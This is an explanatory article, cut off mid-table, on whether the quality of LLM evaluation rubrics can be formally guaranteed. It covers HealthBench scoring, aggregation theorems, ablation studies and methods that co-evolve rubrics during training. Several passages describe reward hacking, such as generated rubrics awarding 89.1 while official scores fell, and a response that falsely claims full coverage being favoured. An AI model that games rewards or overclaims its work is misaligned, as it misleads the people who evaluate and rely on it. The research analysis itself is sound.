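# Can the quality of an evaluation rubric be formally guaranteed, or only audited?

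## Rubrics, judges and what a guarantee of quality would mean

A rubric is a written list of criteria for scoring a piece of work. Teachers used rubrics to mark essays and exams long before computer scientists adopted them, and much of the vocabulary still comes from educational measurement. In artificial intelligence, the work is usually an answer from a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, and the marker is usually a second language model. Developers use the scores to compare systems and, increasingly, to train them, so a fault in a rubric can affect how a model behaves. The question is whether anyone can guarantee a rubric's quality, as a proof guarantees a theorem, or whether people can only inspect rubrics and report what they find.

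### Criteria, weights and judges

Each item of a rubric is a criterion, a statement such as "mentions fluid resuscitation" that is true or false of a given response. Its weight is the number of points assigned to it according to how much it matters, and is negative for behaviour the rubric's author wants to penalise. The judge, which many papers call the verifier, is the person or model that decides whether the response meets each criterion. The target quality is what the author wants to measure, such as whether medical advice is sound. People write rubrics because they can seldom observe this quality directly.

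*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) classifies rubrics by how finely they divide the assessment. A holistic rubric gives one overall mark, an analytic rubric gives a mark for each dimension, such as accuracy or clarity, and an atomic rubric gives a yes or no on each of many small propositions. Medical benchmarks tend to use atomic rubrics. Under the rules for *PanCanBench* (2026), a benchmark on pancreatic cancer, rubric writers are asked to make every item a complete sentence, give it at most ten points, positive or negative, and avoid partial credit where they can. *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026) allows partial credit. It multiplies each criterion's weight by 1 if the criterion is met, 0.5 if it is partly met, 0 if it is omitted and −0.5 if the response makes an error.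 One response in that paper met one of seven equally weighted criteria, partly met three and omitted three, so it scored (100/7) × 2.5, or 35.71 points out of 100.

The usual score is a weighted sum divided by the most points a response could earn:

$$\text{score}(x,y)=\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\,c_j(x,y)}{\sum_{j:\,w_j>0} w_j}$$

Here x is the question, y is the response, w_j is the weight of criterion j, and c_j is 1 if the judge finds that the response meets the criterion and 0 if not. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) presents an open-source toolkit built around this form. HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations, also uses it, and 262 physicians wrote the benchmark's more than 48,000 criteria.

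*OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a case in which a clinician asks about a patient with haemophilia, a clotting disorder. The patient is bleeding into a joint, and their blood pressure keeps falling despite treatment with clotting factor. The table scores two invented responses on three of the rubric's four criteria. Response A explains how to give fluids but never mentions calling for help. Response B opens by telling the clinician to call the rapid response team but leaves out fluids.

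| Criterion | Points | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call for help within the first one or two sentences | +10 | 0 | +10 |
| Mentions fluid resuscitation | +7 | +7 | 0 |
| Fails to direct the user to emergency help | −10 | −10 | 0 |
| Total | | −3 | 10 |
| Score (total divided by 17) | | −0.18 | 0.59 |

Two of these criteria test nearly the same thing, one by awarding points and the other by deducting them, so Response A loses twenty points for a single omission. A response that covered fluids but sent the clinician for help only in its fourth sentence would miss the ten points for promptness, avoid the penalty and score 7/17, or 0.41. Whether that is the right score for late advice in an emergency is a medical question that can't be settled by arithmetic.

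Even with the verdicts fixed, scoring conventions differ. Ravichandran and colleagues raise every negative conversation score to zero. According to *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026), the official HealthBench protocol lets a conversation keep a negative score and applies a floor of zero only to the average over all conversations. A model that scored −0.18 on one conversation and 0.59 on another would average 0.21 under the official protocol and 0.29 with the floor on each score.

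### The score as a training reward

In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, each answer receives a numerical reward, and training makes highly rewarded answers more likely. This suits mathematics and programming, where the reward can be computed from an answer key or a set of test cases. The haemophilia question has no answer key, since many different replies would be acceptable and no program can recognise them by comparison with a stored answer. For such questions, developers often use a reward model trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) notes that these models need large numbers of comparisons and tend to pick up superficial features such as length.

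The method uses the rubric score as the reward. For each of about 20,000 medical prompts, a language model used a reference answer to write a rubric, with 7.5 items on average. The policy, the model being trained, produced 16 responses to each prompt. A small judge model, GPT-4o mini, scored them against the rubric, and the training algorithm pushed the policy towards responses that scored above the average of the 16. Training on an answer key is the special case in which the rubric has one criterion, that the answer matches the key.

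Gunjal and colleagues compared two ways of turning a rubric into a score. In explicit aggregation, the judge scores each criterion separately and a formula computes the weighted total. In implicit aggregation, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives a single mark from 1 to 10. Implicit aggregation did best, with relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, over training on a judge's mark without a rubric. The smaller gain is arguably better evidence because GPQA-Diamond has an answer key, while HealthBench performance was itself graded with rubrics, by the same judge model that supplied the rewards.

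### Four places where error can enter

A misleading score can come from the criteria, the judge's verdicts, the aggregation into one number, or how someone uses the result. Tests of rubrics often do not distinguish between these sources. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) argues that the usual evidence, agreement between judges or improvement in a trained model, does not separate the quality of the rubric from that of the judge, and can fail to expose a rubric that is clear and consistent but about the wrong thing.

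Their own list covers nine faults in the rubric itself. The wording may be subjective or require a check that the judge cannot make. One item may combine several requirements. Criteria may be missing, redundant, misaligned with the task, too rigid or easy to game, and the weights may be wrong.

A judge can give wrong verdicts even with a sound rubric. Rao and Callison-Burch note that judges can be sensitive to the order of options, vary from run to run, and let one criterion influence their verdict on another. In their test, two judge models marked three research assistants on the same 931 criteria and agreed on 78.5% of individual verdicts. Both ranked Google's system above OpenAI's, but the gap was statistically significant under only one judge (p = 0.003 versus p = 0.219). It is not always clear whether the judge or the rubric caused a bad verdict. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues,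 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a judge told to look for helpful, factual and clear answers, which gives a high mark to a fluent reply that invents a 60-day return period when the shop allows 30 days. A better judge or a more precise criterion might have caught the error. The paper therefore treats the judge and rubric as one instrument, so the same judge with two different rubrics counts as two evaluators.

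Combining a rubric's verdicts into a score can fail even when every verdict is right. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two replies to someone asking how to get to a campus. One names two ways to travel and mentions the cost. The other recommends a single option in at most twelve words. With weights of 0.35 on each of the first reply's two merits and 0.15 on each of the second's, the first reply wins by 0.70 to 0.30. Swapping the weights makes it lose by the same margin. The rubric lists all four merits without ranking them, so it doesn't justify either result.

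Pan and colleagues gave six open-weight models the exact criterion scores for 1,345 such conflicts and explicitly told them to withhold a verdict, but the models still named a winner in 9% to 81% of cases. In a similar test, models with step-by-step reasoning switched on broke this rule only twice in 9,720 judgments. The failures without reasoning are a reason for caution about implicit aggregation with a weak judge, even though implicit aggregation has produced good training results.

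Stated weights can also be wrong. Aich and colleagues found that 10 of 48 expert-written rubrics gave heavier weights to less essential criteria. This finding is tentative, because a language model playing five expert personas decided which criteria were essential. Sign errors are easier to establish. One chemistry item published by Gunjal and colleagues states what the answer "must not" assume and has a weight of −1, so a response that avoids the mistake loses a point if the formula is applied literally. A medical item in the same collection describes the fault itself, so its weight of −1 is correct. Giving both items the same sign therefore scores one of them incorrectly. The training runs used a positive weight for all such items on the premise that each describes good behaviour, which is false for the medical item.

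A score that ranks two systems correctly on average may be a poor basis for approving a particular answer. Training is the most demanding use of a rubric, because the model learns to produce whatever scores well, including responses unlike any that people used to check the rubric. When the score rises but the target quality does not, researchers call this reward hacking.

### What "quality" covers

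People who call a rubric good may mean that it covers what matters and contains no needless or mistaken criteria. They may mean that it is reliable, so that a response gets the same score from different judges, on different runs and under equivalent wordings. They may also mean that it separates good responses from bad ones, or that it resists optimisation, so that a response cannot easily earn a high score while defeating the purpose of the criteria.

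These properties can conflict. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, measure discriminative power by how well rubric-based scores predict people's preferences on fresh pairs of responses, and they warn that a rubric tuned to separate responses needs an additional check on coverage. For example, if every model under test already tells the clinician to call for help, a criterion for doing so won't separate their responses. Tuning for separation would then give no reason to keep the criterion, even though it matters for patients.

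Roy and colleagues put six methods of producing rubrics through the same audit, and each came first on at least one measure. AgentEval produced the rubrics on which judges agreed most, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.58 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Auto-Rubric produced the ones that were hardest to fool, though about 30% of deliberately deceptive responses still got through. A guarantee of "quality" would therefore have to specify which property it covers.

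### Theorems, statistical guarantees and audits

A formal guarantee is a theorem: given certain assumptions, a statement holds in every case they cover. Pan and colleagues prove several for the aggregation step. They take the set of all weightings that the rubric permits and compute the smallest and largest possible gap between two responses,

$$\Big[\min_{w\in W} w^{\top}x,\ \max_{w\in W} w^{\top}x\Big],$$

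where x now lists the differences between the responses, criterion by criterion, and W is the set of permitted weightings. Their rule declares a winner only if the whole interval lies on one side of zero. Permitting more weightings can then withdraw a verdict but never reverse it. They also prove that no rule can declare more winners without sometimes naming one that a permitted weighting fails to support. Nobody has to sample responses to know these things. The theorems do, however, take the criterion scores as given.

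A statistical guarantee is also a theorem, but it bounds how often errors occur and depends on how the data were collected. Suppose that experts re-mark 600 verdicts drawn independently and at random, and disagree with the judge on 30 of them, or 5%. Hoeffding's inequality adds a margin of √(ln 20 / 1200), or about 5 percentage points, so with 95% confidence the judge's true rate of disagreement with those experts is below 10%. The bound covers only responses from the same source as the sample. When that source is a policy in training, each update changes it, and the old sample guarantees nothing about the new responses.

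An audit checks a finite set of cases and reports what happened. It needs the fewest assumptions and can address questions that nobody has formalised, but by itself it proves nothing about the next case. Pan and colleagues include an audit alongside their theorems. They used a program to apply a fixed rule to human raters' own criterion scores, then compared the resulting winners with each rater's overall preference. The two were opposite in 0.6% of 2,707 comparisons. When they replaced each rater's criterion scores with the average of other raters' scores, the figure rose to 28.8%, even though the program again applied the rule without error.

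### A rubric is a specification

The engineering distinction between verification and validation applies here. NASA's *Distinctions between Product Verification and Product Validation* defines verification as proof that a product complies with its requirements, and validation as showing that it accomplishes its purpose in the intended environment. In Barry Boehm's 1984 wording, which GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* repeats, verification checks whether one is building the product right, and validation checks whether one is building the right product.

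A rubric is a specification that lists the requirements for a response. A judge who marks a response against it performs verification. Validation means checking whether the rubric lists the right requirements, which careful marking cannot establish. For example, a response that says fluid resuscitation is unnecessary still meets a criterion that awards seven points for mentioning it. The judge who awards those points has applied a faulty criterion correctly.

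Formally proved software has the same weak point. Computer Things' *Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice* (2025) describes proofs about "leftpad", a function that pads text to a given width. Programmers proved that the output has the right length as the computer counts characters. The proofs are valid, but that property is only a stand-in for what users want, which is text that lines up on the screen. In some scripts, output of the right length doesn't line up.

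### Two answers to the question

One view is that nobody can prove a rubric good, because "good" means fit for what people intend, and a proof cannot establish that. Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*, made this argument about military software. On 5 October 1960 the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, reported a large Soviet missile attack because its radar had picked up the rising moon, which the designers had not foreseen. Smith argued that a proof of correctness relates a program to its designers' model of the world, and that no theory can establish whether the model fits the world. Smith also asked whose intentions should count, in a range from a public that wants peace to a technician told to distinguish a two-volt signal from a four-volt one. A medical rubric raises a similar question about the patient, the physician who writes the criteria and the company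 that trains on them. The software-safety researcher Nancy Leveson, quoted by egdaylight, holds that formal verification "can show only the consistency of two formal models". On this view, tests, expert review and real outcomes can raise or lower confidence in a rubric, but nothing can guarantee its quality.

Defenders of proof accept most of this but still think proofs are worth having. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, points out that physics consists largely of theorems about imperfect models, and that Newton's were good enough to land people on the moon. The objection applies only to the claim that proof makes testing unnecessary. The developers of seL4, a fully verified operating-system kernel, still test it, among other things to confirm that its interface is what they intended. The equivalent for rubrics is to define some part of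 quality exactly, prove what follows, and test the rest. A program that applies Pan and colleagues' rule cannot select a winner that the permitted weightings don't support, so an auditor can skip checking for that error and spend the time on the criterion scores.

The disagreement is over how much of a rubric's quality can be defined exactly. The order of two weighted sums can be, and so can the rate at which a judge agrees with a particular group of experts, once someone has fixed which responses count. Whether a rubric "covers what matters in an emergency" may not be. Computer Things warns that some properties are too hard to express mathematically, and its example is a simpler one, whether people will see two lines of text as aligned.

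## Ablation studies that remove or replace parts of a rubric

Even when nobody can define a rubric's purpose exactly, researchers can test whether part of the rubric makes a difference. They usually do this with an ablation, in which they remove or replace one component, keep everything else the same, and compare the resulting scores. The component may be a single criterion, a whole rubric, or a step in the process that writes rubrics. The score may be how often a judge picks the response that people preferred, or how well a model performs after training against the rubric.

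### What an ablation estimates

Let R be the full set of components and R∖i the same set without component i. An ablation estimates

$$\Delta_i=\mathbb{E}\big[\,U(R)-U(R\setminus i)\,\big]$$

where U is the final score and the average is over test questions and random variation in training and judging. If Δ_i is positive, the component helped on average. The judge, the model and the other components stay fixed, so the result applies only to that combination. A different judge might ignore the component, and a different set of criteria might already do its job. An average of zero can also conceal a component that helps on some questions and harms on others.

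U is only a proxy for the target quality. If U measures the quality of medical advice poorly, even a precise estimate of Δ_i is weak evidence that a criterion improves the advice.

### Removing steps from the process that writes rubrics

*DecoEvo* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2026) alternates between improving two sets of written instructions, one for answering questions and one for writing a rubric for each question, without changing the underlying model. The same model audits the rubrics in two ways. In the structural audit, it checks a generated rubric for missing requirements. In the contrastive audit, it takes two answers with nearly equal rubric scores, judges which is better before seeing the rubric, and then explains what the rubric missed. The model turns these findings into general rules for writing rubrics. A verification step accepts the new rules only if they improve at least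 one audit result on held-out questions without making the other much worse.

The team removed one mechanism at a time and ran each version five times with three underlying models. The table gives the average HealthBench scores, out of 100. HealthBench's official grader assigned these scores based on the physicians' rubrics, which were not used in the optimisation.

| Version | GPT-4o | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
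|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 45.3 | 41.5 | 45.2 |
| No structural audit | 43.6 | 40.2 | 43.7 |
| No contrastive audit | 43.2 | 39.8 | 43.3 |
| Auditor sees the rubric before choosing | 44.0 | 40.5 | 44.0 |
| No selection of nearly tied answers | 43.8 | 40.3 | 43.8 |
| No verification | 42.4 | 39.1 | 42.5 |
| No distillation into general rules | 43.5 | 40.1 | 43.6 |

Removing verification lowered scores the most, by 2.4 to 2.9 points. Without this check on revisions, both Qwen models scored slightly lower than when the team left the rubric-writing instructions unchanged and improved only the answering instructions (39.9 and 43.0).

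Removing a step also removes the computation it used, which could explain part of a drop in performance. Chen and colleagues therefore used a similar amount of computation for extra rounds of improving the answering instructions. With GPT-4o, this gained 0.4 points over the version with fixed rubric-writing instructions, compared with 3.6 for the full method, so extra computation is an unlikely explanation. However, every component in the table is part of the rubric-writing procedure. Chen and colleagues didn't remove individual criteria from a finished rubric, so the results don't show which criteria were good.

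The ablations in *PaperGym* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) bear more directly on a rubric's content. PaperGym turns published research papers into exercises in planning research. Each question comes from a paper's goal and background, and ten criteria test the method and experiments that a model proposes. A language model drafts some criteria from the question alone and others with access to the paper's actual method and experiments, then keeps the most important ones. The team trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, for 200 steps on each of six versions of the data and tested it on two benchmarks, one for innovation in methods and one for experimental design.

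| Version | Innovation | Design |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 10.76 | 8.58 |
| Full pipeline | 14.16 | 10.45 |
| Only criteria drafted from the question | 13.19 | 10.24 |
| Only criteria drafted with the paper's solution in view | 12.29 | 9.34 |
| Only criteria about innovation | 14.13 | 9.93 |
| Smaller model extracts the content of the papers | 13.19 | 9.78 |
| Smaller model writes the rubrics | 12.16 | 9.27 |

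Wang and colleagues wanted criteria based on a paper's solution because the solution cannot be inferred from the question alone. Yet removing those criteria lowered scores less (by 0.97 and 0.21 points) than removing the ones drafted from the question (1.87 and 1.11). Scores fell most when a smaller model wrote the rubrics, and the team concludes that rubric quality is the main bottleneck. But some of that drop may have occurred because the original rubric writer, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, also graded the test answers. After the swap, the model being trained no longer learned from criteria written by its future grader.

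The table has one figure for each version, without repeated runs or error bars. Dropping all the criteria about experiments changed the innovation score by 0.03 points, which could easily be chance.

### Replacing the whole rubric

Zhao, Huan and colleagues (2026), in *ReportLogic*, tested rubrics on people as well as models. The task was to decide which of two long research reports was better reasoned. Three trained annotators judged 200 pairs under three conditions: with no rubric, with general definitions of eight aspects of logical quality, and with a rubric that a language model had tailored to each pair. They agreed more with each step:

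| Condition | Agreement between pairs of annotators | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| No rubric | 70.1% | 0.37 |
| General rubric | 78.7% | 0.67 |
| Tailored rubric | 81.7% | 0.71 |

Fleiss' kappa overstates the gain from adding the general rubric here, because its correction for chance agreement depends on how evenly annotators spread their verdicts over "A", "B" and "tie". The published figures imply that chance agreement was about 53% without a rubric and 36% with the general one. If it had stayed at 53%, the improvement in raw agreement would have raised kappa to about 0.55. General definitions still helped, and tailoring them to each pair added much less.

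Agreement of this kind is evidence only of reliability. The tailored rubrics told annotators which passages to inspect and gave examples of good and bad reasoning. Three people who follow the same pointers will tend to agree, even if the pointers cause them to miss a serious flaw elsewhere. Zhao and colleagues also found that model judges matched human verdicts best with tailored rubrics, but this comparison favoured the tailored condition because annotators had used tailored rubrics to produce those verdicts.

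*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared rubrics written by models with rubrics written by people, using 1,147 pairs of responses with known human preferences. Annotators wrote the human rubrics from the instructions, without seeing the responses. Each model then judged the pairs with no rubric, its own rubric and the human rubric, while its prompts and settings stayed the same. DeepSeek-v3.2 chose the preferred response in 38.8%, 57.8% and 84.9% of pairs respectively.

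The paper describes the difference between model-written and human rubrics as a 27% gap, but the gap is 27.1 percentage points (57.8% versus 84.9%), a relative improvement of 47%. Across seven models the gain ranged from 22.1 to 28.3 points. The gain is this large partly because the team favoured pairs in which the worse response was longer, better formatted or more confident, which is also why DeepSeek scored below chance without a rubric. The gap might be smaller on ordinary pairs.

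One of the pairs shows how a rubric can reverse a verdict. A user asks for Java code that converts every possible SQL database query into the format of another database, MongoDB. The human rubric requires the response to admit that handling all cases is unrealistic. The model's rubric calls for particular software libraries and requires full coverage, so it favours a response that falsely claims to handle everything over one that admits the problem and offers a partial solution.

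*Rubricon* (2026) uses a replacement test that doesn't require pairwise human preferences. It scores the same responses with generated and expert rubrics, then measures how similar the two rankings are. The method works on any benchmark with expert rubrics, including HealthBench, but it assumes the experts' criteria are correct.

A generated rubric can also make a judge less accurate than having no rubric. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) measured this on two sets of paired responses, JudgeBench and Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE). The paper's method, Recursive Rubric Decomposition (RRD), splits any criterion that too many sample responses satisfy into narrower ones, then removes criteria that overlap or that favour a weaker model's answers over a stronger model's. The figures below are the percentages of pairs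 in which the judge chose the correct response.

| Rubric | GPT-4o, JudgeBench | GPT-4o, PPE | Llama 3.1-405B, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 67.1 | 57.4 |
| Written from the prompt alone | 42.9 | 55.2 | 41.5 |
| Written after seeing eight sample responses | 66.8 | 64.7 | 56.0 |
| Full RRD | 73.3 | 73.7 | 64.8 |

Adding rubrics written from the prompt alone lowered accuracy in every test. Adding a rubric written from both the prompt and sample responses raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 11.2 points on JudgeBench, but lowered it by 2.4 points on PPE and lowered Llama's accuracy by 1.4 points on JudgeBench. The gain in the first test therefore did not carry over to a different benchmark or a different model.

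Full RRD scored 62.3% on JudgeBench when the sample responses came only from GPT-4o, and 72.4% when they came only from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Shen and colleagues attribute the difference to more diverse reasoning. But JudgeBench includes mathematics and knowledge questions, so Gemini's samples may also have put correct answers into the rubric, and part of the gain would then come from giving the judge those answers.

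*C2* (Kawabata and Sugawara, 2026) found almost no average effect when small models judged with rubrics they had written themselves. On 300 difficult pairs, adding a randomly chosen rubric changed the accuracy of a judge based on Tulu3-8B from 50.3% to 48.3%, and that of one based on Qwen3-8B from 61.0% to 62.4%. The rubrics did affect the judgments, but the good and bad effects cancelled out. With rubrics that GPT-5 rated highly, the two judges scored 58.5% and 74.7%, and with rubrics it rated poorly, they scored 39.6% and 49.3%.

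These gaps probably overstate what someone could achieve by picking out good rubrics in advance, because GPT-5 rated each rubric partly on how well it distinguished the preferred response from the rejected one. A rubric that pointed towards the preferred response was therefore more likely to be rated good.

### Two criteria for the same warning

Removing a component can also show no effect even when the component matters a great deal. In a hypothetical example, a rubric for questions about paracetamol has one criterion for stating the maximum daily dose and another for warning the patient not to exceed it. Developers train a model on each of four versions of the rubric and count how many answers contain a proper dosage warning.

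| Dosage criteria in the rubric | Answers with the warning |
|---|---|
| Both | 90% |
| First only | 90% |
| Second only | 90% |
| Neither | 40% |

Removing either criterion alone has no effect, so a developer who ablates them one at a time might conclude that both are unnecessary. Deleting both would remove the warning from half of all answers. Each ablation result is correct, but it applies only while the other criterion remains.

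One remedy is to average a criterion's effect over every order in which the criteria could be removed. Here each criterion has an effect of 0 if it is removed first and 50 points if it is removed second, so its average effect, known in game theory as the Shapley value, is 25 points. The number of training runs grows quickly, because ten criteria have 1,024 possible subsets and each could require a separate run. Removing criteria in pairs takes only 45 runs and would reveal this duplicate, but it would miss a requirement that three criteria share.

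*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey by Chen and colleagues, defines a rubric's criteria as "mutually independent units". A judge may well be able to mark the two dosage criteria independently, but their effects on a trained model still depend on each other.

Components can also depend on each other in the opposite way, when each needs the others to work. In the six separate *DecoEvo* ablations with GPT-4o, the losses add up to 11.3 points, but the full method gained only 4.4 points over using no optimisation, so the losses can't be shares of the total gain. The 2.9-point loss without verification shows that the rest of the system works badly without it, not that verification alone would add 2.9 points.

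Overlapping criteria can sometimes be reweighted instead of deleted. Shen and colleagues used responses without preference labels to estimate how strongly criteria were correlated, then adjusted the weights so that similar criteria did not dominate the score. Compared with equal weights, this raised GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench from 70.0% to 73.3%.

### Missing criteria, model graders and few runs

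Removing criteria from a rubric cannot show that one is missing. If a medical rubric never mentions drug interactions, ablating each of its criteria will not expose the gap. Such gaps are common in generated rubrics. Zhang and colleagues found that five methods of writing rubrics recovered between 26% and 54% of the human criteria. The full *DecoEvo* method recovered 51% on HealthBench. Replacing a generated rubric with a human one can reveal a missing criterion, as with the SQL request, but only if the human rubric includes it.

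The measure used to score an ablation may itself be flawed. In *PaperGym* a language model graded the answers, and HealthBench's official grader is also a language model. If such a grader favours long answers, an ablation may credit a criterion that merely makes answers longer. *RubricBench* avoids this problem by using human preferences, but its results still depend on the judge. With the same human rubrics, GPT-4o mini reached 73.4% and Gemini 3 Flash 85.3%. Some judges noted that a response failed an essential criterion and chose it anyway, so a better rubric can produce only a small gain because the judge doesn't follow it.

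Many reported differences are also small compared with the variation between runs. Kawabata and Sugawara trained their system three times, and the Qwen3-8B version averaged 71.0% on the RewardBench2 benchmark, with a standard deviation of 1.3 points. Replacing its trained rubric writer with an untrained one gave 70.7%, a difference too small to be evidence of an effect on that benchmark.

Shen and colleagues varied how many rejected criteria RRD allows before it stops. With equal weights, accuracy on JudgeBench was 68.6%, 67.4%, 70.0% and 66.3% for limits of 5, 10, 15 and 20. There is no clear trend, and the best and worst settings differ by only 13 of the 350 pairs. The main results use the limit of 15, which scored highest of the four, so they may slightly overstate RRD's accuracy.

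### Finding harm that reading would miss

Despite these limits, ablations can expose harmful components that look reasonable. A programmer reading the rubric for the SQL request might approve of a criterion that names a suitable library, and the harm becomes visible only when the rubric selects the wrong response. Shen and colleagues found that the general criteria a model writes from a prompt alone lowered GPT-4o's JudgeBench score by 12.7 points, even though a reader might find little to object to in them.

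*DecoEvo* also tested the plausible rule of keeping a revision to the rubric-writing instructions if it raises the score of the current answers. With GPT-4o, this rule slightly lowered the official HealthBench score, from 40.9 with no optimisation to 40.3. The generated rubrics were still awarding 89.1 out of 100 at the end, which is an example of reward hacking.

Kawabata and Sugawara turned this kind of test into a way of training better judges. For each pair they generated 16 rubrics and measured how each one changed the judge's preference, using the margin

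$$m(r)=\log p(\text{preferred}\mid r)-\log p(\text{rejected}\mid r)$$

where p is the judge's probability of choosing a response when it has rubric r. A positive margin means that the judge favours the right response. If m₀ is the margin without a rubric, a rubric counts as helpful when m(r) is greater than both 0 and m₀, and as misleading when it is less than both. They trained one model to write rubrics like the helpful ones and another to recognise and ignore the misleading ones. Average accuracy across four benchmarks rose from 55.0% to 58.3% with Tulu3-8B and from 74.7% to 78.5% with Qwen3-8B, compared with judges trained without rubrics.

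Leaving the misleading rubrics out of the training data lowered accuracy on three of those benchmarks by an average of 3.6 and 2.8 points, the largest losses in the ablations. The labels depend only on whether a rubric moves the judge towards the preferred response, so a rubric that does so for a bad reason, such as rewarding length when the better response happens to be longer, still counts as helpful.

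## Evolution analysis that tracks how criteria change during training

Some training methods rewrite the rubric while the model is still learning. An evolution analysis tracks these changes, whereas an ablation compares finished versions of a rubric. Researchers record which criteria the method added or dropped, which proposals it adopted, and whether the wording grew longer or more specific. Papers often present this analysis as evidence that the rubric improved.

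### Criteria that every response meets

The reason for rewriting a rubric lies in how the usual training algorithm turns scores into learning. It samples a group of responses to the same question, often eight, and computes an advantage for each one:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma}$$

Here r_i is the response's reward, r̄ is the group's average and σ is the standard deviation. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely. A criterion that all eight responses meet adds the same amount to every reward, and subtracting the average cancels it. Once a model always tells the clinician to call for help, the haemophilia rubric's ten points for doing so stop affecting training. If all eight rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

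Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, measured how often all responses to a question received equal rewards. When a model alternated on a fixed schedule between learning to answer questions and learning to write rubrics, this happened for 32% of 100 test questions after 200 steps and 44% after 1,000. Their own method, RACE, switches to rubric writing when too many groups of responses have high and nearly equal rewards. With RACE, rewards were equal in 24.5% of 32,653 groups, and in 95.5% of those tied groups every response scored at least 0.8.

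The team concludes that the responses had come to meet all the criteria. That is plausible, but a small judge model gave each response one overall mark instead of a verdict on each criterion, so some ties may be real differences that it missed.

Dropping a criterion that every response meets is risky because the model could later fail it without lowering its rubric score. *EvoRubric* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) limits this risk by keeping a fixed base rubric and retiring only criteria added during training.

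Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning*, train models to answer questions about sound recordings. Their method drops criteria that every response meets or every response fails, since these don't affect the comparison within the group. A fault that all the responses share can therefore disappear from the rubric. If too many criteria remain, the method adopts those with the largest standard deviation. Among eight responses, a criterion that four meet has a standard deviation of 0.50, and one that seven meet has a standard deviation of 0.33.

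Yu and colleagues report that the criteria grew more advanced as the model improved. Adoption alone is weaker evidence of this, because this rule adopts whichever criteria divide the current responses most evenly. It could adopt a larger share of proposals because the criteria got better or because the responses became more varied.

### RLCER tests criteria against an answer key

A stricter rule also asks whether a criterion separates responses in the right direction. RLCER, the method that Sheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) describe in *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics*, does this for mathematics problems. One model both solves the problems and writes criteria for judging the reasoning:

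1. The model makes eight attempts at a problem, and a program compares each final answer with the answer key.
2. The model reads an attempt and proposes 5 to 15 criteria for good reasoning.
3. A separate judge model decides whether each attempt meets each criterion.
4. The method keeps a criterion if the verdicts vary and their correlation with correctness is above 0.2.
5. Attempts earn reward for a correct answer and for meeting the surviving criteria. The rubric writer earns reward according to the share of its criteria that survive.

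Suppose four of the eight attempts are correct. If three correct attempts and one wrong one meet a criterion, the correlation is 0.5 and the method keeps the criterion. If two correct and two wrong attempts meet it, the correlation is zero and the method drops it.

Eight attempts is a small sample, and expert audits that use small samples have the same problem. If a criterion is unrelated to correctness and a random four of the attempts meet it, it still survives when at least three of those four are correct. The probability of this is 17/70, or about 24%.

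A criterion can also correlate with correctness for superficial reasons. One of the rubrics published by Sheng and colleagues awards three points for setting out the cases hierarchically, for example in bullet points, with counts and justifications. If tidy attempts are more often correct, the method may keep this criterion even though the layout does not help solve the problem.

During training, the average correlation between meeting the criteria and answering correctly rose. It stayed flat in an ablation that rewarded the rubric writer only for correct formatting. Some of this rise is expected, because the full method rewards the writer for criteria that pass the correlation threshold. The benchmark results are more independent of that reward. The 8-billion-parameter model beat one trained on correctness alone in six of seven tests, for example scoring 37.5% against 34.8% on the 2024 AIME,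 a mathematics competition. It did worse on medical questions, scoring 36.5% against 38.3%.

In another experiment, the team rewarded attempts only for meeting the criteria, and accuracy still improved, whereas random rewards did not improve it. The answer key still affected the rewards because it determined which criteria counted. RLCER therefore needs tasks with known answers, which Sheng and colleagues name as a limitation.

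### SERPO tests criteria against its own ranking

*SERPO* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on a fixed set of open-ended questions that have no answer key, such as those in HealthBench. It uses no human labels or stronger model. Frozen copies of the original model write the criteria and judge the responses.

For each question, the judge estimates the probability that each of eight responses meets each criterion. A weighted average of these estimates ranks the responses. The method picks three responses with well-separated scores, labels them Good, Normal and Bad, and stores them with the responses from the two previous visits to the same question. On every third visit, the rubric writer reads the stored responses and their labels and proposes up to five criteria that would explain the differences.

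Each criterion then receives a utility:

$$d=v\,a,\qquad v=4\,\mathrm{Var}(z),\qquad a=\max\!\Big(0,\ \frac{C-D}{P}\Big)$$

Here z is the criterion's score for each stored response, with penalties reversed so that higher is always better. C is the number of response pairs that the criterion orders the same way as the labels, D is the number it orders the opposite way, and P is the total number of pairs compared. The factor of 4 makes the largest possible variance term equal to 1.

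Take one stored response of each label, with scores of 1, 0.5 and 0. The mean is 0.5 and the variance is (0.25 + 0 + 0.25)/3, or 0.167, so v is 0.67. The criterion orders all three pairs correctly, so a is 1 and the utility is 0.67. Other patterns do worse:

| Good | Normal | Bad | Variance term v | Agreement a | Utility d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
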